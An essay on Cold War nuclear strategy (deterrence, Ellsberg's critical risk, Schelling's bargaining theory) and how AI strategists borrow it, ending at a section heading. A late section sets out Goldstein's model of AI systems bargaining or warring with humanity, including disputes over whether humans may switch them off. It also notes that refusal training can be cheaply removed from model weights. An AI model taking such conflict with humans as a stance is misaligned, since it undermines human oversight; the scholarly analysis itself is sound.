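# Cold War strategic studies as a model for AI strategy research

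## Cold War strategic studies and its use in thinking about AI

Strategic studies is the study of how force and the threat of force serve political ends. During the Cold War it was mostly the study of nuclear weapons, and from 1946 on civilians did much of the thinking. They were economists, mathematicians, physicists and political scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. They advised on military policy from think tanks, universities and government posts, and became known as defense intellectuals.

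Some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now read the nuclear theorists for guidance. These AI strategists study how states, companies and institutions should act as AI grows more capable. Many have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. They see the nuclear theorists as an earlier group that had to reason about a technology before anyone had experienced its worst effects. Whether that group is a good model depends on how well its reasoning worked.

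### From depth charges to hydrogen bombs

RAND grew out of the "operational research" of the Second World War, in which scientists studied combat data to find better ways of using new weapons. *Scientists At War*, an American Heritage history of RAND's early years, gives an example from the spring of 1941, when British aircraft were attacking German submarines but damaging few of them. The crews set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet, because a submarine that saw the aircraft two minutes ahead could dive about that far. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues found that this assumption was true on average but didn't help, because the pilot could no longer see a submarine at that depth and would almost certainly miss it. The submarines he could still locate had spotted him late and were only about twenty-five feet down. The command reset the charges to twenty-five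 feet, and the attacks became so much more effective that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces, feared that peace would send such scientists back to universities and industry. At a lunch near San Francisco on October 1, 1945, he pledged $10 million of leftover research money to a civilian group that the Douglas Aircraft Company would house. The group was called RAND, from "research and development", and its first report, according to RAND's *Our History*, was a satellite design in May 1946. RAND left Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit with a loan from the Ford Foundation, but the Air Force remained its client.

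Two mathematicians at RAND, Olaf Helmer and John Williams, pushed the organization beyond engineering. Williams was keen on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Applying it to states required knowing what they valued, so RAND set up divisions for economics and social science. These divisions brought in people such as Bernard Brodie, a political scientist who had already written on the atomic bomb at Yale.

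In December 1951 Brodie joined three colleagues in a secret study of the coming hydrogen bomb. They laid circles of blast and burn damage over maps and found that fifty-five bombs of twenty megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill thirty-five million people. One of the four, the missile specialist Jim Lipp, dropped out after three weeks because he could not bear the work. Brodie concluded that bombing targets inside the Soviet Union was no longer rational, because the reply would make it "national suicide". Yet he and the two others who finished the study agreed, with hardly any discussion according to American Heritage, that the United States had to build the bomb first.

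Three other strategists are often mentioned alongside Brodie. Albert Wohlstetter led RAND's studies of how American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist at RAND and then Harvard, treated conflict as a form of bargaining. Herman Kahn, a physicist by training, became notorious for asking in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. In *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979), Schelling placed Brodie first among the founders "in time and in distinction".

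### Why civilians led

Blackett had records of past attacks, but the nuclear strategists had only the two bombings of Japan, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and no war between two nuclear powers. Kahn used this lack of evidence to justify their work. In a 1965 passage quoted in Wilson's *Military Wisdom and Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Kahn wrote that nuclear war lay so far outside experience that doctrine had to rest on "abstract and analytical considerations". If he was right, generals' years of service give them much less authority on nuclear doctrine, and an economist with a good model may have as much as they do.

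The civilians also thought that the armed services were poorly suited to the work. In *Strategy as a Science*, Brodie (1949) complained that rank stifled criticism, "the stage of infallibility being attained at approximately the fourth star." In the 1970s, he added in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that deterrence did not appeal to soldiers because it left the initiative with the enemy; they saw it as a by-product of being ready to fight. Alain Enthoven, an economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon in 1961, blamed training. He says in the American Heritage interview *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right* that a man who has spent his life developing bombers will tend to want more of them even after technology has overtaken them.

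Brodie claimed that civilians "working quite independently of the military" had produced almost all the basic ideas. He was not a neutral witness, and the civilians' independence had limits. Enthoven recalls that RAND's analysts could contradict the Air Force, but that this freedom depended partly on confidentiality, so they did not talk to the press, the Army or the Navy.

Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, thinks the civilian strategists dismissed military experience too quickly. He points to Fleetwood, an American war plan of 1948, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on some 70 Soviet cities. The planners expected several million casualties but did not expect the bombing to win the war. They assumed that Soviet forces would then invade Europe and that a long conventional war would follow. The planners had just fought a world war, and their sober judgment counts against the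 idea that soldiers had nothing to contribute. It counts for less after the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile, when, as Wilson concedes, the nature of war changed and officers, like the civilians, had to extrapolate.

### Deterrence, second strike and a small game

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. Brodie put it at the center of nuclear policy in 1946. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but that after the atomic bomb it was to prevent them.

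Many people took this to mean that two nuclear arsenals would cancel each other out. Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. A journalist had claimed that aggression would be insane even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were dispersed to ten places, each in a shelter that only a direct hit could crack, the chance of one surviving the attack would be about one in a million, so they would not deter it.

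On this view, deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles. The force has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six and focus on the one the defender is least prepared to clear.

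Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND economist, turned the argument into a small model in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The model has two players, the United States and the Soviet Union, and each can choose to Wait or Strike. Every outcome has a payoff, a number for how much a player values it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet leaders score continued peace at 100 and being struck first at 0. Suppose also that American bombers are exposed, so few would survive to retaliate, and Soviet leaders therefore score striking first at 80.

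Peace beats attack, 100 to 80, so they will wait if they are sure that the Americans will wait too. But they cannot be sure. If they put the chance of an American attack at *q*, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) on average, while striking is worth 80 whatever the Americans had planned. Once *q* passes 20 percent, striking looks better. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, and in general it is

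(peace − striking first) ÷ (peace − being struck first).

If the American weapons were moved into submarines, a Soviet first strike would bring terrible retaliation, so its payoff would drop to, say, 10, and the critical risk would rise to 90 percent. The Soviet leaders would then wait after an ambiguous radar signal that might have led them to strike first in the earlier case.

Ellsberg declined to call his table a game, but it becomes one if both sides face the payoffs above. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both sides waiting is an equilibrium, since a side that attacks a waiting opponent gets 80 instead of 100. Both sides attacking is also an equilibrium, because a side that is certain of being attacked does better by striking than by waiting. War can therefore start even if neither side wants it, because each fears that the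 other will attack out of fear.

Strategic stability usually means that neither side gains by striking first, though the term has never had an agreed definition. More weapons do not always increase it. Ellsberg considered a plan to put missiles in Europe that would be unprotected and slow to launch. Few would survive a Soviet attack, so they would barely lower the Soviet payoff for striking first, perhaps from 80 to 78. But they would greatly strengthen an American first strike, lowering the Soviet payoff for being struck from 0 to, say, −100. The critical risk would then fall from 20 percent to 11, so missiles meant to deter war would give the Soviets reason to strike first at a lower perceived risk of an American attack.

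These calculations depend on payoffs that somebody has to guess. Brodie never accepted that the balance was delicate. He thought human inhibitions against monumental risks were far too strong, and an attack without a preceding crisis so improbable that it was "not a possibility worth spending much money on." That dispute is about what leaders are like, so the calculations cannot settle it. Ellsberg claimed only that his scheme was "a machine for asking useful questions", and that officials who rejected such models as simplistic then made decisions using cruder ones they never wrote down.

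### What AI strategists borrow

AI governance researchers study which rules, institutions and agreements should steer the development and use of AI. Macrostrategy, a label associated with the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is the study of which present choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. Researchers in both fields have learned from the nuclear theorists to picture rivals as players with payoffs and to look for threats or promises that would keep them from disaster. Under one recent proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Researchers in both fields also borrow the nuclear theorists' tools, such as crisis games and the anonymous questioning of experts, and their role as outsiders who advise the powerful but have no authority themselves. RAND itself has returned to AI questions.

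These borrowings can succeed or fail independently. For example, a forecaster can poll a panel of experts without using a theory of deterrence, so a flaw in that theory would not discredit the poll.

The fullest survey of the borrowing is Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work, then followed up reference lists. She kept works whose main subject was AI risk or governance and which drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations, and those that only wanted existing law extended to particular uses such as autonomous weapons. Forty-three works remained, and she sorted them by the problem they address:

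- **Early development of a transformative technology.** Several authors study the years around 1945, including physicists' attempts at secrecy and the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal for international control of atomic energy.
- **International security and strategy.** Here are the models of races and the adaptations of deterrence. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, found that spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.
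- **International institutions and agreements.** Many of these works discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most stress the limits of the idea.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The model is the nuclear power plant. Wasil and colleagues would have developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

Hatz's main finding is that most uses of the nuclear comparison do not depend on AI being like a bomb. The nuclear case provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people state how the two situations differ. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and countries could see a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI the same way. Finally, it broadens the range of policies people can imagine, because serious people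 once proposed that nations hand their most dangerous technology to an international body, and governments listened for a while.

The argument is sensible, but it makes the analogy very hard to fault. If a nuclear policy carries over to AI, the comparison has helped, and if it does not, Hatz counts the failure as a lesson too. Her selection also favors the analogy, since she included only works that draw a recommendation from the nuclear case. The review describes how people use the precedent, but it was not designed to measure whether the precedent improves their reasoning.

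### Where the comparison strains

The most common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a warhead. Restricting it as a weapon would also affect medicine, software and much of the economy. Hatz reports that scholars therefore tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole. AI's effects may also arrive slowly. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that general technologies have taken years or decades to spread, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima was instantaneous and visible to all.

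Private firms also lead AI development, while governments ran the Manhattan Project and its Soviet counterpart. Each player in Ellsberg's table is a state, but an AI company has its own payoffs and may refuse its government's requests or act without the government's knowledge.

Verification is the third difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to see. Some writers in Hatz's survey suggest that inspectors could instead monitor chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, who support this approach, acknowledge that chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and that hardware controls cannot contain a trained model once it has been released. Western aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but Rehman doubts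 that anything comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligence. He adds that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, a problem with no nuclear parallel.

The objections apply most strongly to proposals to copy an institution. Hatz is right that a concept can withstand them better, but deterrence requires that whoever threatens to punish an act can tell when it has happened. If nobody can detect a rival's violation, AI resembles the Cold War less, and a condition that deterrence theory depends on is also missing.

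### Three questions for the record

Ekmektsioglou (2024) argues in *We Don't Know as Much About Nuclear Strategy as We Think We Do* that nobody knows whether the Cold War theorists' ideas about controlling a nuclear war would have worked, because no such war occurred. She reports that US Strategic Command simulates limited nuclear strikes in its annual exercise, and that every year they lead to full-scale escalation. Exercises are weak evidence about how a real war would go, but there is little other evidence.

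Judging Cold War strategic studies by the outcome of the Cold War also conflates three questions: whether the diagnosis was right, whether policy followed it, and whether the result was better for it. On the diagnosis, Wohlstetter and Brodie, who were colleagues at RAND, disagreed about how close the danger was. On policy, RAND credits its 1954 bomber-base study with moving the United States from a first-strike to a second-strike posture, but an institute's account of its own influence needs checking against what the war planners did. Judging whether the result was better requires some idea of what officials would have done without the advice, which is hard to establish because there was only one Cold War.

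## Schelling's bargaining theory, from Berlin and Vietnam to agreements about AI

Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining came closer to a real test than most nuclear theory did. In July 1961 he advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons in a confrontation over Berlin. Four years later the United States bombed North Vietnam in a way that closely matched his account of how force can change an opponent's mind.

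### Bargaining between enemies

Schelling set out the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and applied it to military policy in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He started from the idea that enemies usually have some interests in common. Two countries quarreling over a city, for example, both want to avoid destroying each other. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game, because each player wants to do better than the other but also needs the other's cooperation to avoid a result both would hate. The players are bargaining even if they never speak, since each one's moves show the other what it will accept and what it will fight over.

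Players who cannot talk can still agree if one solution stands out to both of them. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such a solution a focal point, which each player picks because they expect the other to pick it. He thought wars stay limited for the same reason. Armies stop at a river, a coastline or an old border. Governments give up poison gas altogether because both sides can recognize "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas allowing some gas would require them to agree on an amount.

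A bargainer can also gain by giving up options, which Schelling called commitment. He imagined two trucks carrying dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. The driver who plainly cannot reverse will get his way, because only the other driver still has a choice. Commitment can make promises believable too. Schelling's example was a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim's promise to keep quiet is not believable, because he will have good reason to break it once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, so that the kidnapper could punish him for talking by revealing the secret.

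A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless his companion rows, the companion will not believe him. If he instead rocks the boat, so that it might tip over even if he does not want it to, the companion has a reason to start rowing.

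Schelling also coined the word compellence, for using threats or limited force to make an opponent do something or stop something it is already doing. A state can try to deter an attack by making a threat and waiting, but to compel an opponent it usually has to start doing harm and continue until the opponent complies. The opponent therefore needs to know what to do, by when, and that the harm will stop once it complies.

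### How much risk each side will bear

In brinkmanship, both sides let the risk of disaster rise until one gives way. In an invented example, two states dispute a city, and each scores getting its way at 100 and nuclear war at 0. The challenger scores backing down at 90, while the defender, which would mind it more, scores it at 70.

If a side holds out, there is a chance *r* of war, and at best the other side gives way. Holding out is then worth 100 × (1 − *r*) on average. The challenger compares this with 90 and will accept a risk of up to 10 percent. The defender compares it with 70 and will accept up to 30 percent. In general, the most risk a side will bear is

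(winning − yielding) ÷ (winning − disaster).

Now suppose the crisis unfolds in rounds, with alerts and troop movements that carry a 3 percent risk of war in the first round, 6 percent in the second, 9 percent in the third and 12 percent in the fourth. The challenger holds out for three rounds and yields before the fourth. It loses because it cares less about the city. It would lose even if it had more weapons, as long as war would be a disaster for it.

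The chance of getting through three such rounds without war is 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.91, or about 83 percent. Before the challenger gave way, the two sides had run about a 17 percent risk of nuclear war, which is more than the challenger would have accepted for the city at the start. If it had known the defender's numbers, it would have yielded at once. But the challenger can't learn those numbers by asking, because a defender has every reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

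### A nuclear signal over Berlin

West Berlin lay a hundred miles inside East Germany, and the Soviet bloc had far more troops nearby than the West could send. In late 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began to threaten the city's Western status. If his forces destroyed an American division on the road to Berlin, the US president would have to accept defeat or consider using nuclear weapons.

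Schelling wrote about that choice in a memo dated July 5, 1961, which the historian Francis Gavin quotes at length in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026). Kennedy had the memo with him on the weekend of July 21, as he prepared a speech to the nation on the Berlin crisis. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression".

Schelling doubted that the Soviets would believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war. He also saw little point in a nuclear battle around Berlin, which would either pause or "blow up into general war". He wanted the United States to plan instead for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". American commanders would choose each target for what Soviet leaders would conclude from the explosion, and destroying it would be "incidental". As Gavin reads Schelling's memo, the United States had to be ready to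 explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory for no military purpose. Gavin assumes that Schelling meant this for a time when the West was already losing a conventional battle, though Schelling does not say so explicitly in the memo.

Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought the exchange would not stop where Schelling wanted. In a 1983 interview that Gavin found in Nitze's papers, Nitze said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would reply with twelve. Eventually, he said, somebody would decide that the point was "to use the advantages for a first strike". He called it "a mug's game". Nitze was speaking twenty-two years later and had little patience with academics, but his argument about escalation does not depend on his memory.

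Ellsberg's model of surprise attack helps explain the danger of Schelling's demonstration. The demonstration was supposed to frighten Soviet leaders into conceding, but the same fear could push them past their critical risk, the point at which striking first looks better than waiting. The brinkmanship calculation leaves out this danger because it gives each side only two choices, holding out and yielding. Gavin adds that Soviet officers might have mistaken a single explosion for the start of a larger attack.

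Schelling could have replied that frightened leaders have good reason to stop, and nobody has tested this. Still, his plan had to create enough fear to win a concession but not enough to provoke an attack, and he had no way of knowing how much fear would do either.

### Bombing as a message

By 1964 North Vietnam was guiding and supplying the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, and American officials wanted to make it stop. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and, in Gavin's words, Schelling's "friend and protégé", argued over how to do so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a heavy attack at the outset, which McNaughton called a "full/fast squeeze". The alternative, which he called "progressive squeeze-and-talk", combined messages to Hanoi with "a crescendo of additional military moves" that Washington could halt, continue or speed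 up at any point.

President Johnson chose gradual bombing, which began in February 1965. The aim was to persuade North Vietnam's leaders that worse would follow if they kept supporting the insurgents, not to defeat their army. The first missions did so little damage that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had estimates of it deleted from public reports. Three years of bombing did not make Hanoi give up the war in the South.

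Ellsberg took part in the decisions of 1964 and 1965 and later studied them. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), a draft for a discussion group, he blamed the failure partly on confused signals. Washington never gave Hanoi precise demands. Internal papers listed some, such as withdrawing the soldiers and organizers who had gone south, but officials disagreed about how hard to press and wanted to be free to compromise. Some backed "squeeze-and-talk" because it left open what the talks would be about.

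The threats were no clearer. In February 1964 Johnson and his secretary of state publicly warned those who directed and supplied the insurgency. Infiltration grew over the following months, and the United States did nothing about it. It bombed the North in August, after the Tonkin Gulf incident, but justified the raids as a reply to attacks on American forces. When the Viet Cong then struck American aircraft and an officers' quarters, the United States did not respond.

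Ellsberg traced this hesitation to the presidential election. Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, advocated bombing, and Johnson stood to win by a huge margin if he seemed to be the candidate who would not bomb. Ellsberg thought Hanoi's leaders probably paid more attention to the campaign than to the warnings. They could see that American voters did not want a large war in Asia, and they knew they could make any war a long one.

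Even a clear threat might have failed. Ellsberg's critical risk, when applied to a threat, is how sure the opponent must be that the threat will be carried out before yielding is the better choice. Suppose Hanoi's leaders scored holding out unpunished at 100, giving up the South at 10 and the worst American punishment at 0. Yielding would then have made sense only if they were at least 90 percent sure of that punishment. Ellsberg judged that their critical risk was very high, that the risk they perceived was low, and that the United States could do little to change either.

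Accounts differ on how far Schelling was responsible. Gavin writes that the Johnson administration, through McNaughton's plans, "employed Schelling's belief" that measured bombing could coerce. Ellsberg thought a conscious application of the theory "highly unlikely". Two influential advisers, Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, had proposed coercing North Vietnam as early as 1961. Ellsberg believed that Schelling and Herman Kahn had put into general terms what officials around them already assumed. He also found signs that McNamara and Bundy had drawn confidence from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when limited pressure had worked.

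*The Strategy of Conflict* came out a year before Taylor and Rostow made their proposal, and McNaughton's friendship with Schelling shows how its ideas could have reached the Pentagon, but neither fact shows that the bombing depended on them. Schelling's view of the approach is easier to establish. In *Arms and Influence* he admired the Tonkin Gulf raids as an "expressive bit of repartee", and he wrote that a similar bombing campaign against China would probably involve nuclear weapons.

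Ellsberg considered the bombing "a fair test of the theory", regardless of who had inspired it. A defender could object that the United States broke Schelling's rules for compellence, since it never told Hanoi what to do or by when. Ellsberg answered that officials sent vague signals because they and the public were divided over the war, not because they hadn't read Schelling. The theory treated conflict as a duel between a president and a single foe, so it left out the divisions that made clear signals impossible. Ellsberg's argument is the better one, because a method of coercion that works only for united governments with clear aims is of limited use to a divided government with unclear aims.

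### Stability against coercion

While he was advising on nuclear signals, Schelling was also writing about how to prevent nuclear war. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin warned that the superpowers were partly "trapped by our military technology" and might stumble into a war that neither wanted. They proposed that each side accept that it could not disarm the other, and negotiate limits to keep it that way. Gavin points out that Schelling's two other books recommend exploiting the fear of such a war. In Gavin's view, American policy pursued both goals, though only prevention was stabilizing.

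The goals can be compatible. A state can put its missiles in submarines, so that nobody gains by striking first, and still let the risk of an accident rise during a crisis. They conflicted in practice because the United States had promised to defend West Germany against a larger conventional army. To make the promise believable, it sought weapons that could destroy Soviet forces early in a war, and such weapons give the other side a reason to strike first.

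Gavin also thinks that Schelling and his colleagues relied on poor history. They feared a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, but only the place of that attack was unexpected. Washington had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. Schelling and his colleagues also believed that mobilization timetables had dragged Europe into war in 1914, whereas most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political decisions. These corrections remove much of the evidence that unwanted war was the main danger, but they do not refute the models, which are about incentives and do not depend on these historical cases.

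In Gavin's account, a political bargain ended the Berlin crisis. By 1963 the two sides had implicitly agreed that the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. Kennedy could have learned little about how to reach this bargain from Schelling's memo or the literature on stability.

Some advisers at the time thought such a bargain had to wait for a test of nerve. Dean Acheson, in *Report by Dean Acheson*, called negotiation "worse than a waste of time and energy" until the "conflict of wills" was resolved. The settlement came after years of confrontation, so Acheson may have been right that the test had to come first. Even if he was, Schelling's theory would explain why the Soviets were willing to bargain but not what the two sides agreed on.

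Defenders of the theory point to arms control. If enemies share an interest in avoiding war, each can gain from limits on its own weapons, and even from the other side having missiles that can survive an attack. This reasoning arguably lay behind the 1972 treaties that restricted missile defenses and long-range missiles, which many people credit with making the arms competition more predictable. Looking back in 2013, Schelling called the pursuit of stability "sensible, simple, and effective." Gavin is less impressed, noting that after 1972 both sides competed to build more accurate and harder-to-detect weapons, and their relations got worse. The treaties may still have helped, since nobody knows how many weapons the superpowers would have built without them.

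### Promising restraint

AI strategists have used Schelling's ideas about threats, for example in the sabotage proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, focus on promises. They consider a future in which the United States leads in developing AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Its rivals may fear that this will give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get what it wants in every area and to keep that power indefinitely. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but fear of it could be enough to provoke a preventive war. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its rivals, that is, not to threaten their survival as countries.

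Schelling's kidnapping victim faces the same difficulty, since he too has to make a promise that he will later be free to break. A simple version of Patell and Guest's model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that each side would lose 40 in a preventive war and that the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling the rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. A rival that is certain it will be trampled will choose war, because it would lose less. The restrained government therefore wants to prove that it is restrained.

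In this example, a government can't prove good faith by accepting a large loss up front, because an aggressive government would accept any loss that a restrained one would. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 140, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 later.

A public promise is different because only a government that breaks it suffers the penalty. In this example, the penalty would have to reach 100 before an aggressive government kept its word. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. A government's intentions may also change, through an election or because leaders who were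 once sincere are tempted by power.

Patell and Guest therefore look for something closer to the victim's confession. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But AI might make the United States so rich that it would not miss the chips, or so strong that it could take them back. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would then have to check that the weapons worked as described, that nobody could fool their sensors, and that the United States had no other weapons.

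Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with trampling, but developers cannot yet make them do so reliably. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply undo its training to refuse. Even a system that refused might help build a successor that would assist with trampling.

Patell and Guest concede that the more drastic of these measures are far outside what American officials would consider today. They also propose milder ones, such as more congressional control over first strikes and closer oversight of secret weapons programs. Some of these could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that the weapons were coming.

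The outlook improves when rivals are unsure. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 80 percent, the chance that the United States would then get it at 80 percent, and the chance that it would then use it for trampling at 75 percent. Multiplied together, these give a 48 percent chance of trampling. With the losses assumed above, the rival prefers war if that chance is greater than 40 percent, so it attacks. If American measures lower the last figure from 75 percent to 50, the total falls to 32 percent and the rival waits, even though it does not fully believe the American promise.

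As in Schelling's Berlin plan, success depends on a threshold inside another government that Washington cannot observe. But a mistake here would be less dangerous, because too much reassurance reduces the United States' freedom of action somewhat, whereas too much fear can start a war.

If Hanoi learned more from Johnson's campaign than from his warnings, a government weighing an American promise about AI would probably look beyond official statements and study elections, Congress and the AI companies. It might not distinguish the companies from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, as a sign of American national power.

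### Bargaining with AI systems

Some researchers apply the theory to AI systems that bargain on their own behalf. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He uses a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, war is worth 40 percent of the original pot to each side (0.5 × 0.8). Any split that gives each side more than 40 percent is better for both than fighting.

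In this model, rational parties fight only if something prevents a deal, and Goldstein expects three obstacles to be unusually serious between humans and AI. The first is disagreement about who would win. If each side puts its own chances at 70 percent and expects war to yield 56 percent of the pot after losses from the fighting, no split can satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely because tests measure AI abilities poorly and there would be no earlier wars to learn from.

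Another obstacle is that AI systems keep improving. Suppose humanity's chance of winning a war is 70 percent now but will be 20 percent in a few years. War is worth 56 percent of the pot to humanity today but will be worth only 16 percent later. The AI systems could promise not to demand a better deal once they were stronger, but humanity would have little reason to believe them. It might therefore attack early, and the AI systems, expecting this, might attack first. Compromise is especially hard if the two sides disagree about whether AI systems may improve themselves or humans may switch them off, since any concession changes who would win the next dispute.

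Goldstein's third obstacle comes directly from Schelling. Even at war, both sides might prefer to limit the fighting, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Human armies have relied on focal points such as borders and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, in which case humans could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for their own. The computers that run the systems may also be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many people.

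Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI abilities, trading with AI systems and even giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect as a focal point. Today's language models learn from human writing and probably recognize most human conventions already. But they may have nothing of their own for those conventions to protect, and a border would help only if they cared about the territory behind it.

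The model also applies only while the two sides are roughly equal. Goldstein acknowledges that systems far stronger than humans would not need to bargain. If AI improves as quickly as he fears, the period of rough equality could be short. For most of the argument, he also treats AI systems as one side and humanity as the other, much as Schelling treated governments, although he expects divisions among AI systems to make them less able to fight.

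AI systems may also bargain with each other, perhaps on behalf of companies or governments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), a forum post, starts from the possibility that AI systems could make commitments that humans cannot. Researchers might train a system to follow a fixed bargaining policy and develop tools that let others inspect it. The policy could depend on the other side's policy. In the post's example, a system called Alice demands everything if it can prove that its opponent, Bob, would give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

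If Bob has already committed to taking 70 percent, the two demands are incompatible, and each system does whatever it has committed to do when bargaining fails, which may mean conflict. Alice could try to prevent this by refusing to learn about Bob's commitments, so that Bob would gain nothing by making one early. But Bob could do the same, and both might then commit without knowing what the other has committed to. The model leaves out bluffing, reputation and the choices of human developers, so it shows how such a clash could happen but not how likely it is.

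Binding commitments would therefore help a state that wants to promise restraint, since its main problem is that nobody believes it, but they could make a dispute over shares worse. Schelling's truck driver gains nothing from being unable to reverse if the other driver cannot reverse either. One reader of the post proposed softer commitments, under which each side would punish an excessive demand in proportion instead of fighting over everything. If both sides insisted on 51 percent, each would end up with 47 percent, which is slightly worse than an even split but much better than a war.

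## Game models of a race, from the prisoner's dilemma to AGI

Many people who think AGI could end in catastrophe also think that no country can safely stop building it, because its rivals would continue. They often call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

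Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, gave the game its name. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can keep silent or betray the other. Whatever his partner does, a suspect is better off betraying him. So they betray each other, although each would have done better if both had kept silent.

The prisoner's dilemma fits an arms race easily. In an example from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, a country loses 1 point by building nuclear weapons, but can take 2 from its rival if it alone has them. If neither builds, both score 0. If only one builds, it scores 1 and its rival scores −2. If both build, both score −1. Building is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. By the 1970s, political scientists such as Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis were using this reasoning to explain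 how states get stuck in races they would rather avoid. Jervis stressed that a country arming for its own protection alarms its neighbors, especially if they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Deciding whether to use the weapons is a different game from deciding whether to build them. Ellsberg's game of waiting and striking is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to give up.

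What a treaty needs depends on which game the race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break the agreement even if the other keeps it, so the agreement has to include some punishment for violations. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident that the other will, so the agreement mostly needs a way to check that both sides are complying.

Formal models of an AI race begin with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They studied how rival teams' abilities, their hostility and their knowledge of each other affect the precautions they take, and so the chance of disaster. They did not model why the teams invest in the race at all, but later models include this.

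### RAND's two countries

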